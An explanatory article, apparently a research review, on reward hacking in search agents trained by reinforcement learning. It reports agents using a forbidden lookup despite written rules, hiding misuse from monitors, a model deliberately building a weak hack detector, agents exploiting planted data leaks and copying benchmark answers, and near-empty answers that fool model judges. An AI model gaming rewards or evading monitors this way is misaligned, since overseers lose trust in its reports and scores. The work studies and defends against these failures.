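Before training, the models broke the restriction in only one to nine of every 1,000 rollouts, but that was enough for training to make the lookup nearly universal. All three conditions held, since the tool was available, the models occasionally tried it, and it worked far more often than searching. The written rule had no effect on the reward, so training overrode it.

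Li and colleagues treat all unauthorized use as deception. The word seems too strong for most of these rollouts, because in at least 85% of them the agents did not hide what they had done. The reward did not favour hiding it, and the pattern changed when the researchers added a penalty for detected misconduct.

In one comparison, a second model, frozen during training, read the full transcript and wrote a critique of any misconduct. The agent lost reward if a fixed verifier accepted the critique. The Qwen3-4B agent kept using the lookup in 97.3% of rollouts, and its undisclosed use rose from 7.4% to 48.5%. With a simpler frozen monitor, which only gave a verdict, use of the lookup fell at first and then rebounded. Li and colleagues think that once a disguised rollout gets past the monitor, training reinforces the disguise. The same selection process that favours shortcuts then also favours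 ways to avoid a penalty. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, likewise warn that a monitor that works early in training may later miss the hacks the model has learned.

The proposed remedy trains the monitor along with the agent. The monitor must quote the suspicious behaviour and the evidence against it word for word, then explain the connection. A program checks that the quotations occur in the transcript, and the verifier, a fixed language model, decides whether they support the accusation. The monitor earns reward for accusations that are upheld and loses it for false ones. The agent loses reward only when an accusation is upheld.

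This reduced use of the lookup to zero in all three models, starting from agents that had learned to cheat. The agents also answered more questions honestly than they had before any training, so they had learned to search. The quotation check was essential. Without it, the verifier accepted about half of the false accusations, and the agent kept using the lookup in more than 99% of rollouts. The monitor could be much weaker than the agent. With a 3-billion-parameter monitor, the 8-billion-parameter agent still stopped using the lookup and answered 47.8% of questions correctly.

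General safety training did much less to stop agents from using the forbidden lookup. Li and colleagues filled about half of each training batch with ordinary prompts about helpfulness and safety, and all three agents still used the lookup at least 99.8% of the time. Those prompts contained no forbidden search tool, so the agents could score well on them without learning to avoid it.

The experiment is the clearest demonstration that an outcome reward can produce a shortcut in a search agent. It is also an easy case for the remedy, because the agent's instructions forbid the lookup and every use leaves a visible tool call that the monitor can quote. If an agent finds an answer key among ordinary search results, the transcript may contain no rule to cite. The models were also small, and a larger one might disguise the shortcut in ways that a monitor takes longer to learn.

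### Guessing first and checking afterwards

An agent can also take a shortcut without a leak or a forbidden tool, by guessing an answer and then looking only for evidence that confirms it. Under the guess-and-verify hypothesis, outcome rewards encourage this whenever an answer is hard to find but easy to check, because checking a guess takes less work and earns the same reward.

The behaviour is well documented in science problems. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that reached the correct answer by guessing, numerical search or checking candidates, without the derivation the problem was meant to test. These made up 2.2% of solutions on common problems, 28.3% on Olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. They were especially common on problems with short, easily checked answers. These figures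 are probably too low, because the automatic judge found only 61% of the cases human experts had identified.

In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it replaces the intended number theory with a search. Yet a whole number has only one prime factorization, so the matching product proves the answer. The method therefore works for someone who just wants the six primes, though it makes the problem a poor test of number theory. Other cases are worse, such as when a model recalls a plausible answer, checks it against one condition and never rules out the alternatives.

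The same distinction applies to search. An agent may well learn guess-and-verify from questions like those in BrowseComp, because their answers are easier to check than to find. If the agent guesses a person's name and then confirms every clue in the question, its answer is well supported, but if it stops after the first clue that fits, it may have found one of many people who match that clue.

The idea that training causes the habit is still a conjecture. Ren and colleagues examined finished models, which could also have picked up guessing from the human writing they learned from. To test the idea in search, a developer could train two agents on the same questions, rewarding one only for correct answers and the other also for checking every clue, and then count how often each stops early.

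Instructions can reduce shortcut-taking. On a hard set of mathematics problems, telling a model to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if it had no valid derivation cut its reported accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%. The instruction removed most of the correct answers reached by shortcuts, but it also reduced the share of correct answers with a sound derivation from 41.2% to 35.2%.

### Do the habits carry over?

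Li and colleagues tested their agents in the training environment. A model that learns to use Insider Lookup there may have learned a narrow habit, such as calling that tool whenever it is listed, or it may have learned to look for the easiest source of reward, which would affect other tasks too.

Useful habits carry over to other tasks. Training DR Tulu 2 on science and finance also improved it outside those fields, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes skills transferring between domains. Bad habits probably carry over too, at least in some cases.

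The most worrying evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of reward hacking, which did not involve search agents. Hu and colleagues write that reward hacking may generalize to sabotage of research, citing a 2025 study, and to autonomous cyberattacks, citing a 2026 study of reward-seeking. Li and colleagues report that in the 2025 study, a production model asked to build a detector for reward hacking wrote a convincing prompt that it had deliberately designed to miss subtle hacks. This shows that a model that has learned to cheat can go well beyond repeating a trick that once earned reward, but it doesn't show how often a search agent would do so after copying from answer keys.

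Other studies measure how trained models behave when a new task offers a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier agents on three kinds of machine-learning task, each with a flaw planted in the data. Exploiting the flaw raised an agent's score on a public test but not on a hidden one. In one kind of task, records from the same user appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a user's typical result instead of predicting it.

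The agents exploited the flaws in 57.1% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 did so most often, in 76.1% of its runs, and Kimi K2.5 least often, in 20.8%. Half of the runs included a rule against leakage and similar tricks. The average rate was 54.0% with the rule and 60.2% without it, and most of the difference came from one model, GPT-5.4. The runs without the rule are weak evidence of cheating, because the agents were told to maximize the public score and a data scientist might have done the same. Exploiting the flaws despite the rule is harder to excuse. Most of the agents usually showed in their transcripts that they were aware of the flaw, by naming it or questioning the method before using it anyway.

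These were also the conditions the selection model would predict to be favourable. The rate fell from 70.7% on datasets of 100 rows to 47.9% on datasets of 100,000, and Prasad and colleagues suggest that honest methods work better with more data. But the study does not show that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour, because that would require comparing versions of the same models from before and after such training.

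There is a reasonable case that the habit stays mostly within test-like settings. A shortcut earns reward only where there is a score to raise and a flaw to exploit, so a model can learn to take shortcuts only when it sees those cues. Nearly all the evidence of widespread cheating comes from experiments with both cues. In *BAITBENCH*, for example, the agents worked in a loop with an automatic scorer and a time limit, conditions much like training. Ordinary use lacks these cues, since a person who asks a search agent about a medicine's side effects gives it no score or answer key.

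Reinforcement learning might also cause a more general change called reward-seeking, in which a model comes to care about pleasing whatever grades it rather than about the task. Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test for this. They used invented documents to teach a model what its grader liked and what another authority, such as its users or the law, liked, then checked which of the two it followed at different stages of reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, and did not find the effect. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because an agent can use a forbidden lookup every time without any general interest in graders.

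The variety of the training may explain why results differ. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which a habit specific to one environment competes with reasoning about how to get reward. Because the reasoning earns reward in every environment and the habit in only one, the reasoning can win as training becomes more varied, even if it starts out much rarer. On this account, an agent trained in a single simulated web with one leaky page would learn to use that page, while an agent trained in hundreds of environments, each with a different flaw, would be more likely to learn to look for flaws.

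This prediction comes from a toy model. Developers now train search agents on more corpora and more kinds of question because variety improves research skills. If the prediction is right, that variety also makes undetected shortcuts more dangerous. To test this directly, researchers could train one agent with Insider Lookup and another without it, then give both a new task with a different forbidden source and no visible grader.

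Even a habit of taking shortcuts only in test-like settings would cause trouble, because developers use tests to decide whether an agent is ready for release, and much real work resembles a test. For example, an agent that has to raise an automatically scored metric overnight, with nobody watching, is in much the same position as the agents in *BAITBENCH*.

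## How do answers leak into the pages an agent can search?

The Insider Lookup was a labelled tool that Li and colleagues planted. Most leaks are accidental and look like any other search result, so an agent can come across one without trying. Leaks include copies of a question set, transcripts that earlier agents left online, ordinary pages that happen to bring a question's clues together, and files on the machine where the agent runs.

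### Where the leaks come from

Researchers who publish a test often publish its answers too, and other people then copy, discuss and correct them. *Glasseek*, released in October 2026, describes five forms of leakage in rollouts on BrowseComp. In four of them, the test's questions and answers appear on the web. In the first, an agent searched for the exact wording of its question, and the search results showed a dataset record containing the answer. In the second, agents opened benchmark records on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, where labelled fields held the reference answer. In the third, agents found research papers that print test questions with their answers as examples.

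The fourth form is leakage through the repositories where developers keep a benchmark's code and data. One agent guessed which benchmark its question came from and downloaded the raw data file. Another found a GitHub discussion in which a user had corrected the spelling of the answer to the agent's question. The agent repeated the correction in its reasoning, but the grader still marked its final answer wrong.

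The fifth kind of leak comes from the published rollouts of earlier agents. Researchers publish rollouts so that others can check their results, and each one contains the question, the search path and the final answer. A later agent taking the same test can find these answers in its search. One agent opened such a log and read an earlier agent's answer next to a mark showing that it was correct.

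Some of the agents were clearly looking for an answer key. The agent that searched for its question's exact wording had first reasoned that the question probably came from a benchmark. But it had already found the same answer in independent sources, so the leak may not have changed its score. Anthropic also reported in 2026 that one of its Claude models recognized BrowseComp during a test and obtained the answers.

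Pages that bring a question's clues together are harder to spot because nobody wrote them as answer keys. For example, an encyclopedia's list of bridges, with columns for the engineer and the year of opening, may be older than the question whose answer it reveals. If an agent can run code or open local files, it may also be able to read the reference answers that the developer stored for the grader. File names and page addresses can leak information too, for instance if a developer names each supporting document after the question it belongs to.

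Which of these leaks reach a simulated web depends on how the developer builds it. A copy of Wikipedia is unlikely to include the records of a public question set, but it may include lists and tables unless the developer removes them. Pages collected from the live web contain whatever was on them that day. This can include the answers to a public test that the developer plans to use later, so the agent may see those answers during training. If the developer writes new questions, as Chen and colleagues did for DR Tulu 2, no copies of those questions exist online at first, but there may still be a page that connects the clues.

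### One table and a four-step question

Suppose a developer writes this question about an invented opera: "Which river runs through the birthplace of the architect who designed the theatre where the opera The Salt Road was first performed?" The agent should need four searches, to find the theatre, the architect, the architect's birthplace and the river. But the corpus also contains a table of operas, and its row for The Salt Road lists all four, so the agent can find the answer in one search.

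A simple retriever can score a page $d$ for a query $q$ by adding up the rarity of the terms they share:

$$s(q,d)=\sum_{w\,\in\, q\,\cap\, d}\ln\frac{N}{n_w}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pages in the corpus, and $n_w$ is the number that contain term $w$. BM25, a widely used retriever, builds on this idea and adjusts for repeated words and page length. Suppose the corpus has 100,000 pages. Five mention The Salt Road, 500 contain "birthplace", 1,000 contain "opera", 1,000 "architect", 2,000 "theatre" and 5,000 "river". The title is then worth 9.9 points, "birthplace" 5.3, "opera" and "architect" 4.6 each, "theatre" 3.9 and "river" 3.0. If the agent pastes the whole question into the search tool, the pages score as follows.

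| Page | Terms it shares with the question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Table of operas | all six | 31.3 |
| The opera | title, opera, theatre | 18.4 |
| The architect | theatre, architect, birthplace | 13.8 |
| The theatre | opera, theatre, architect | 13.1 |
| The architect's home town | birthplace, river | 8.3 |

The table easily ranks first because a multi-hop question includes details from every step, while an ordinary page covers only a step or two. The home town's page, where the agent should have found the answer, ranks last. Even a careful agent might find the table, because it and the opera's page both score 18.4 for a query written for the first step alone, such as "The Salt Road opera theatre". The leak would be weaker if the developer had split the pages into short passages, because the column headings and the row about The Salt Road might then be in different passages.

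A dense retriever would probably rank the table highly too, since no other page covers operas, architects and rivers together. It may also rank a page higher because the page names a familiar answer. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Goldberg, 2026) tested eight dense retrievers, including E5, the model family that Search-R1's retriever comes from. They consistently ranked passages higher for naming an answer that was likely according to the retriever's own model, even when the passage stated the wrong relation, such as the city where a person died when the query was about where that person was born. The bias wouldn't apply to an invented river, but it could raise the rank of a table that contains a well-known name, or of a page that is wrong.

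An outcome reward then reinforces pasting the question because this succeeds more often than research. Suppose a question takes four research steps that each succeed 80% of the time, while pasting the question and reading the right row of the table succeeds 95% of the time. Research then succeeds in only $0.8^4$, or 41%, of rollouts. The gap grows with the number of steps, since research would succeed 80% of the time on a one-step question but only 17% of the time on an eight-step one, while the table would work equally well for both. A leak therefore gives the largest advantage on the long questions that developers write to teach persistence.

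The habit of pasting the question into search can survive training even if only a few questions have such a table. If the agent pastes first and finds nothing, it can still do the research, and it has wasted only one search, which an outcome reward doesn't penalize. Rollouts that paste first score better than the rest of their group on questions with a table and about the same on the others, so training makes the habit more common over a whole run.

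The table is a leak because the developer wanted to teach the agent to link four searches when no such table exists. A user who only wanted to know the river would reasonably be pleased to find the table on the first try. The developer also can't find these questions by picking out the easy ones, because an agent that never pastes the question into a search will find this one hard. Hou (2026), in *Dr. Free*, likewise warns that difficulty alone cannot separate questions that need evidence from several passages from those with a simpler shortcut.

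### How often agents find leaked answers

The best measurements come from already trained agents searching the live web. They measure how often agents reach leaked answers, but not what training on those answers would do. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits the first formal account of the problem to Han and colleagues, who in 2025 looked for Hugging Face addresses among the pages that agents retrieved. The term "search-time contamination" distinguishes this problem from the older one of test questions appearing in a model's training data.

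Wang and colleagues argue that matching addresses in this way misses answers on forums and study sites, and that visiting a dataset's page doesn't prove the agent saw an answer. They therefore separated leakage into three levels. The mildest is a search result from a listed site, such as a dataset host or a collection of exam questions. The second is a page with the question's wording or source but not its answer, and the most serious is a page with both the question and the answer. In one rollout, the agent found its question on Chegg, a homework-help site, dropped its own reasoning and adopted the answer it found there.

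Most of the tests used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. The percentages below are calculated from the reported counts.

| Question set | Questions | Search results included a listed site | Agent retrieved the question with its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 29.8% | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 3.0% |
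| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical part | 149 | 48.3% | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.9% |

MedMCQA comes from medical entrance exams, and websites have been copying its questions for years. How often an agent visits pages containing both a question and its answer also depends heavily on the agent and its search service. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent from Google, visited such pages for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions, while Tongyi did so for fewer than 3% of the full set.

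Tongyi was usually right once it had found a leaked answer. Wang and colleagues report accuracy above 95% in these cases regardless of difficulty, but in their own MedXpertQA results, it answered 73% of the main group of 22 leaked questions correctly.

Wang and colleagues also estimate that leakage raised scores by up to 4 percentage points, with the largest effect on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This estimate is doubtful. It matches the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its accuracy on those where no listed site appeared (20.8%), but the agent retrieved an actual answer for only three of the 149, which could raise the score by two points at most. The same subtraction gives a negative result for MedQA and MedMCQA, where the agent did better on questions without a listed site. They assume that the groups of questions are equally difficult, but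 the groups probably differ, because an agent searches more when it struggles and so comes across more sites.

*Glasseek* has a stronger design because it compares the same questions with and without defences, which block benchmark sites and restrict access to local files. A program first flags queries and page requests that point to benchmark material. A model judge then checks whether the returned content closely matches the question. The table shows results on BrowseComp for five open agents.

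| Agent | Rollouts counted as leaked | Correct on those questions, no defences | Correct on those questions, with defences | Correct overall, no defences | Correct overall, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 63.4% | 58.3% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
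| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 71.3% | 70.8% |

*Glasseek* describes the first column of percentages in two ways. In the text, a rollout counts as leaked only if the judge confirms a match with the question, but the results caption describes the column as the share of rollouts that attempted to reach benchmark material. If the caption is right, the column includes some rollouts in which the agent looked for an answer key and never found one.

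The drop in accuracy on leaked questions after the defences is better evidence that the leaks supplied answers than the high accuracy before them, because the agents might have solved many of those questions anyway. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the figures for Agents-A1 work out at roughly 142 leaked questions, with 130 answered correctly before the defences and 66 after. The loss of those 64 correct answers accounts for the entire five-point fall in its overall score. Apodex-mini had about 42 leaked questions and lost only two correct answers, which could easily be chance.

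Even the larger drops may be partly due to the defences blocking pages that the agents legitimately needed, and the comparison doesn't separate this from the loss of leaked answers. *Glasseek*'s own 9-billion-parameter agent scored 61.6% with the defences on, which is below Agents-A1's uncorrected score but above its corrected one. There is no leakage rate for *Glasseek*'s agent, so its result doesn't show how it would behave with access to a leak.

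These effects on test scores are modest, under one point for three of the five agents, but training could make them much larger. In the selection model described earlier, a shortcut that began in 1% of rollouts became dominant within a few rounds, and Agents-A1 sought benchmark material in about 11% of rollouts. If leaks were as accessible in a training corpus as they are on the live web, an outcome reward would often reinforce successful copying.

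### What each filter catches and what it misses

Blocking sites is the simplest defence. *Glasseek*'s page-reading tool blocks known hosts of benchmark data, including dataset pages on Hugging Face and repositories on GitHub. It also blocks any address that contains a benchmark's name. A developer with a simulated web can delete these pages instead. The filter misses copies on unlisted sites, such as forums or personal blogs, and pages that bring a question's clues together, which can be on any site.

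Text-overlap checks look at what a page contains, wherever it is. Wang and colleagues find the longest run of characters that the question $q$ and the page $d$ have in common, and divide its length by the length of the question:

$$\text{overlap}(q,d)=\frac{\big|\,\text{longest common run}(q,d)\,\big|}{|q|}$$

A word-for-word copy of the question scores 1, but a translation or paraphrase may score close to 0. The table of operas would pass the check because it shares no run of text with the question longer than the title, which is about a tenth of the question's 132 characters. The check can also flag the article that the developer used to write the question, which may be the evidence the agent should find.

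A model judge can catch some leaks that word-overlap checks miss, because it can recognize an answer in different words. Wang and colleagues compared such a judge's decisions with human labels on Medbullets. All the leaks it flagged were real, but it missed one in six. On MedQA, people checked only the cases it had flagged and confirmed about 95% of them. Medical exam questions are a relatively easy setting for this, since few legitimate pages discuss the imaginary patient in the question. In ordinary factual research, the right source also states the answer, so flagging every page that contains it would remove the evidence along with the leaks. The judge therefore has to check whether the page also contains the question, or joins clues that the agent should have connected itself.

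Marker strings, often called canary strings, are unique sequences of characters that the publisher of the questions must add to every file. Developers can then remove any page that contains one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists these strings among the measures against contamination, along with encrypting the data and keeping the answers private. A marker works only if people copy it along with the questions. Someone who corrects a single answer in an online discussion, or prints three questions as examples in a research paper, has no reason to include it.

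Screening queries and search results catches leaks that page blocking misses. When the *Glasseek* agent searched for its question's exact wording, the search result displayed the answer, so blocking the page would have been too late. *Glasseek* therefore also applies its rules to queries and results, filtering out benchmark names and known sources of leaks. But a keyword filter would not catch a query that quotes the question without naming a benchmark. The developer could also reject any query that repeats most of the question, which would stop the pasting in the opera example. The agent might then learn to paste a reworded version, and the filter would block a sensible first search on a short question.

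To prevent leaks on the agent's own machine, the developer uses file permissions to keep the agent's tools from reading reference answers and runs its code in a sandbox, isolated from other files. These measures don't prevent leaks through search results. If the sandbox has open internet access, the agent's code can also download pages that the page blocker is meant to block.

*Glasseek* adds a check based on an agent's behaviour rather than on text when it builds training questions. An agent with web access attempts each new question. If it succeeds in fewer turns than a set threshold, the question counts as easy and possibly open to a shortcut, and another model makes the most searchable clues vaguer. This check could expose the table of operas if the agent happened to paste the question into a search or find the table on its first search. It would miss the table if the agent took a longer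 route to the answer, and it can flag a question whose answer the agent guessed.

None of these filters affects what a model remembers. *Glasseek* gave models BrowseComp questions without access to the web or files. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of them, while open models based on one version of Qwen3.5 averaged 1.5%. *Glasseek* attributes the higher figure to the growing breadth of the models' knowledge, but a memorized answer key would produce the same result. Both broader knowledge and memorized answers make guess-and-verify easier.

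### When filters remove too much

Strict filters can remove many pages that don't leak answers. On MedXpertQA, blocking every listed site would change the search results for 994 questions, but the agent retrieved a leaked answer for only 23 of them. Some of the blocked pages would be useless anyway, but GitHub, for example, hosts documentation for a lot of software, which an agent may need to answer a question about a program's history.

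Content filters can make a question unsolvable by deleting evidence the agent needs. In the opera example, deleting the table leaves the four pages that the agent needs, but a broader rule that deletes every page naming both the architect's home town and its river would also delete the town's own page, which contains the evidence for the last step. The agent could then earn the reward only by remembering the answer or guessing it, and training would reinforce lucky guesses, as it does when a question and its corpus don't match.

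Agents often fail to detect missing evidence because a search tool normally returns its top-ranked passages even if none is relevant. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Selvendran (2026) tested seven agents on 557 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with and without the supporting passages in an index of 21 million passages. Without them, two Qwen3 models declined to answer only 23% of the time on average. When the search tool returned a one-sentence refusal instead of irrelevant text, the models declined 97% of the time, and their rate of wrong answers fell by almost as much as their rate of declining rose.

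Other agents responded differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 57% of the time, up from 28%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory despite the refusal. Search-R1 ignored the refusal and made up retrieved passages. Selvendran removed the passages deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a leak filter causes this damage. It also used an ideal signal for when to refuse, and more realistic detectors did much worse.

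A developer who owns the corpus can avoid most of this by checking the questions again after filtering. The developer could do this by running the link test from Zhang and colleagues' SearchGym on the filtered corpus for each step of a question. If the home town's page in the opera example no longer turns up, the developer can restore it or drop the question.

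## How do agents get credit from a grader without a good answer?

The grader can reward a bad answer even when every page in the corpus is clean. Search agents mostly train against one of four graders: exact match, word-overlap F1, a model judge with a reference answer, or a rubric. The looser graders reject fewer good answers, but they give an agent more ways to score without a good answer. The loopholes below exist even when the reference answer is correct. If the reference answer is out of date, as in the football manager example, any of these graders can reward the wrong rollout.

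### Exact match

Exact match is hard to exploit. The version Wan and colleagues define ignores only differences in capitalization and punctuation, so an agent that answers "Marie Curie or Pierre Curie" gets 0 if the reference is "Marie Curie".

A wrong answer and a refusal both score 0, so, as *EchoSpec* (2026) points out, any guess with some chance of matching the reference answer scores better on average than abstaining.

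*ZeroSearch* also reports that in preliminary experiments with exact match, the agent wrote very long answers to raise the chance of including the correct one. This is puzzling, since a strict comparison gives such an answer 0. It would make sense under cover exact match, a looser version that accepts any answer containing the reference, because an agent can then get credit by listing every candidate it can think of.

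Critics of strict exact match more often complain that it gives too few rewards to learn from. If an agent is right 5% of the time, all five rollouts in a group fail on 77% of questions, and those groups give GRPO no training signal. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by training a model with 0.8 billion parameters on exact match and on two rewards that used F1. They ran three random seeds for each reward and held everything else constant. Their best run raised average exact match from 0.092 to 0.352. Among runs of equal length, the exact-match reward did worst at every seed, even when they measured the results by exact match.

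### Word-overlap F1

F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the answer has $a$ words, the reference has $b$ words and they share $c$, then precision is $P=c/a$, recall is $R=c/b$, and

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2c}{a+b}$$

The table applies this to several answers when the reference is "Marie Curie".

| Answer | Words | Shared with the reference | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
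| Not Marie Curie | 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Marie Curie or Pierre Curie | 5 | 2 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Pierre Curie | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Lise Meitner | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

The second "Curie" in the hedged answer doesn't count as a shared word because the reference contains it only once. Wan and colleagues count distinct words instead, which raises the hedged answer's score to 0.67.

Hedging scores higher than a wrong answer, but whether it scores higher than choosing one name depends on the candidates. An agent that thinks Marie and Pierre Curie are equally likely scores 0.75 on average by choosing one, because the shared surname gives it 0.50 even when the choice is wrong. Hedging would lower its average score. If the candidates are Marie Curie and Lise Meitner, whose names share no words, choosing one scores 0.50 on average, while "Marie Curie or Lise Meitner" scores 0.57 whichever is right. In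 this case, hedging scores higher on average whenever the second candidate is more than three quarters as likely as the first.

Leaving out "or" raises the hedged answer's score to 0.67, and longer lists can also raise the average score. With ten equally likely candidates, all with two-word names and no words in common, an agent scores 0.10 on average by naming one and 0.18 by naming all ten. The incentive to list candidates is strongest when the agent has learned little from its research.

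Rewarding recall alone removes even F1's mild penalty for extra words. Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSearch*, tried this with a search agent, which learned to pad its answers with irrelevant information. They then subtracted a penalty for length:

$$r = R-0.2\,\min\!\left(\max\!\left(\log_2\frac{a}{8b},\,0\right),\,4\right)$$

The agent responded by listing candidates within the limit. An answer can be up to eight times as long as the reference without a penalty, so for a two-word reference the agent can list eight two-word names. The penalty also stops growing at 0.8, so an answer of any length that contains the whole reference still earns at least 0.2.

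When the reward is plain F1, instability is a bigger problem than padding. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, trained 7-billion-parameter agents with PPO on the Search-R1 data. Early in training, the agent rewarded by F1 gave answers with a mean length of 2.85, compared with 2.42 for the agent rewarded by exact match. The F1 agent ended up scoring lower on both measures, with 0.391 versus 0.422 on exact match and 0.471 versus 0.496 on F1.

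The scores fell because the F1 agent increasingly gave no final answer, while its accuracy when it did answer stayed about the same. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the reward giving a missing answer 0, the same as a wrong one. That can't be the whole explanation, because exact match also gives both 0, and under either reward answering never scores lower than not answering. Still, subtracting 0.1 if the agent never searched and 0.1 if it never answered raised the results to 0.429 and 0.525, above the exact-match agent's. The agent can avoid the first penalty by making a single pointless search.

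Jayadas and colleagues saw no such collapse with F1, and *R1-Searcher* (2025) also got better results from F1 than from exact match. Jayadas and colleagues conclude that F1 does better unless the agent stops answering, and that nobody yet knows what makes it stop.

One of their F1 rewards gave 0.1 to any well-formed answer that shared no words with the reference. If one of five rollouts earns this 0.1 and the other four earn nothing, standard GRPO gives the wrong answer an advantage of 2, the same as it would give a lone correct answer.

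Adding terms to the reward gives the agent more ways to earn partial credit. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, trained a search agent on the sum of F1 and four terms for good conduct, such as whether the answer's words appeared in the retrieved passages. By step 1,000 the training score was near 0.50, but exact match on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. To fix this, Verma multiplied the conduct terms by $F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so that a completely wrong answer earns nothing for conduct. The multiplier is 0.73 for a correct answer and 0.37 for a hedge such as "Marie Curie or Pierre Curie", so the hedge still earns half the conduct bonus that a correct answer would.

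### A judge that is usually right

A model judge takes the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and outputs whether the two answers agree. It can accept "The Blue Album" and "Weezer" as the same record, and reject "Not Marie Curie" when the reference is "Marie Curie". Wu and colleagues found that an agent trained with a judge as its reward scored 34.7 and 19.5 points higher than agents trained with their two recall rewards. However, they scored the agents with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge and had also trained the winning agent with such a judge, so the comparison favours that agent.

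A judge with a low error rate can still give most of its rewards to wrong answers. Suppose an agent is right 5% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are right and the judge accepts 47.5 of them on average. It also accepts 95 of the 950 wrong answers. Two thirds of all rewards therefore go to wrong answers. In general, if the agent's accuracy is $p$ and the judge accepts a share $t$ of right answers and $f$ of wrong ones,

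$$\text{share of rewards for wrong answers}=\frac{(1-p)f}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

| Agent's true accuracy | Accuracy according to the judge | Share of rewards for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 91% |
| 5% | 14% | 67% |
| 20% | 27% | 30% |
| 50% | 53% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 3% |

The same judge is thus adequate for easy questions and poor for very hard ones. Under exact match, when the agent cannot solve a question, all eight rollouts score zero and the question has no effect on training. But with this judge, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight wrong answers earns a reward, and training then reinforces whatever that rollout did.

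According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, random errors at these rates would only slow learning, but an agent can exploit errors that follow a pattern. Suppose the judge accepts a certain empty phrase 60% of the time, giving it an average reward of 0.60. On a question the agent solves 5% of the time, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.14, about a quarter as much as the phrase. On a question the agent solves 80% of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.78, which is more than the phrase. With these error rates, the phrase earns more whenever the agent's accuracy is below 59%. A developer who chooses harder questions to teach persistence therefore also increases the agent's incentive to fool the judge.

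### Near-empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a 2025 training run by Zhao, Liu and colleagues that collapsed. Their model had begun to write answers of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting them even though it had the reference answer to compare them with. Wu and colleagues had used the same judge to train their search agent.

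Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten near-empty answers, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in several languages. They used three sets of mathematics problems and two sets of general questions. The table shows how often some judges accepted these answers. Its second column covers the set of factual and commonsense questions, which is the closest to what search agents do.

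| Judge | Average, all five sets | Average, factual and commonsense set | Highest rate for one answer on one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 66.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 51.4% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 10.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 9.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 0.7% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 0.9% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.9% |

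These tricks fooled the strongest commercial judges much less often on factual questions than on mathematics, which suggests they would have worked less well for a search agent. But average success rates understate the risk in training, because an agent needs only one phrase that works and has thousands of rollouts to find it.

Larger judges were not reliably better. Among the Qwen models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low error rates and agreed well with GPT-4o, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted more empty answers. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts cut the 72-billion-parameter model's average error rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt cut the larger model's error rate on grade-school mathematics problems from 87.6%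 to 0. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and some answers there make no sense without the question.

The researchers trained the last judge in the table, Master-RM-7B, to fix this problem. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these openings wrong. They then added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The new judge rejected nearly all the empty answers, none of which had appeared in the added examples. Its agreement with human graders was as high as GPT-4o's, so it had not simply become stricter.

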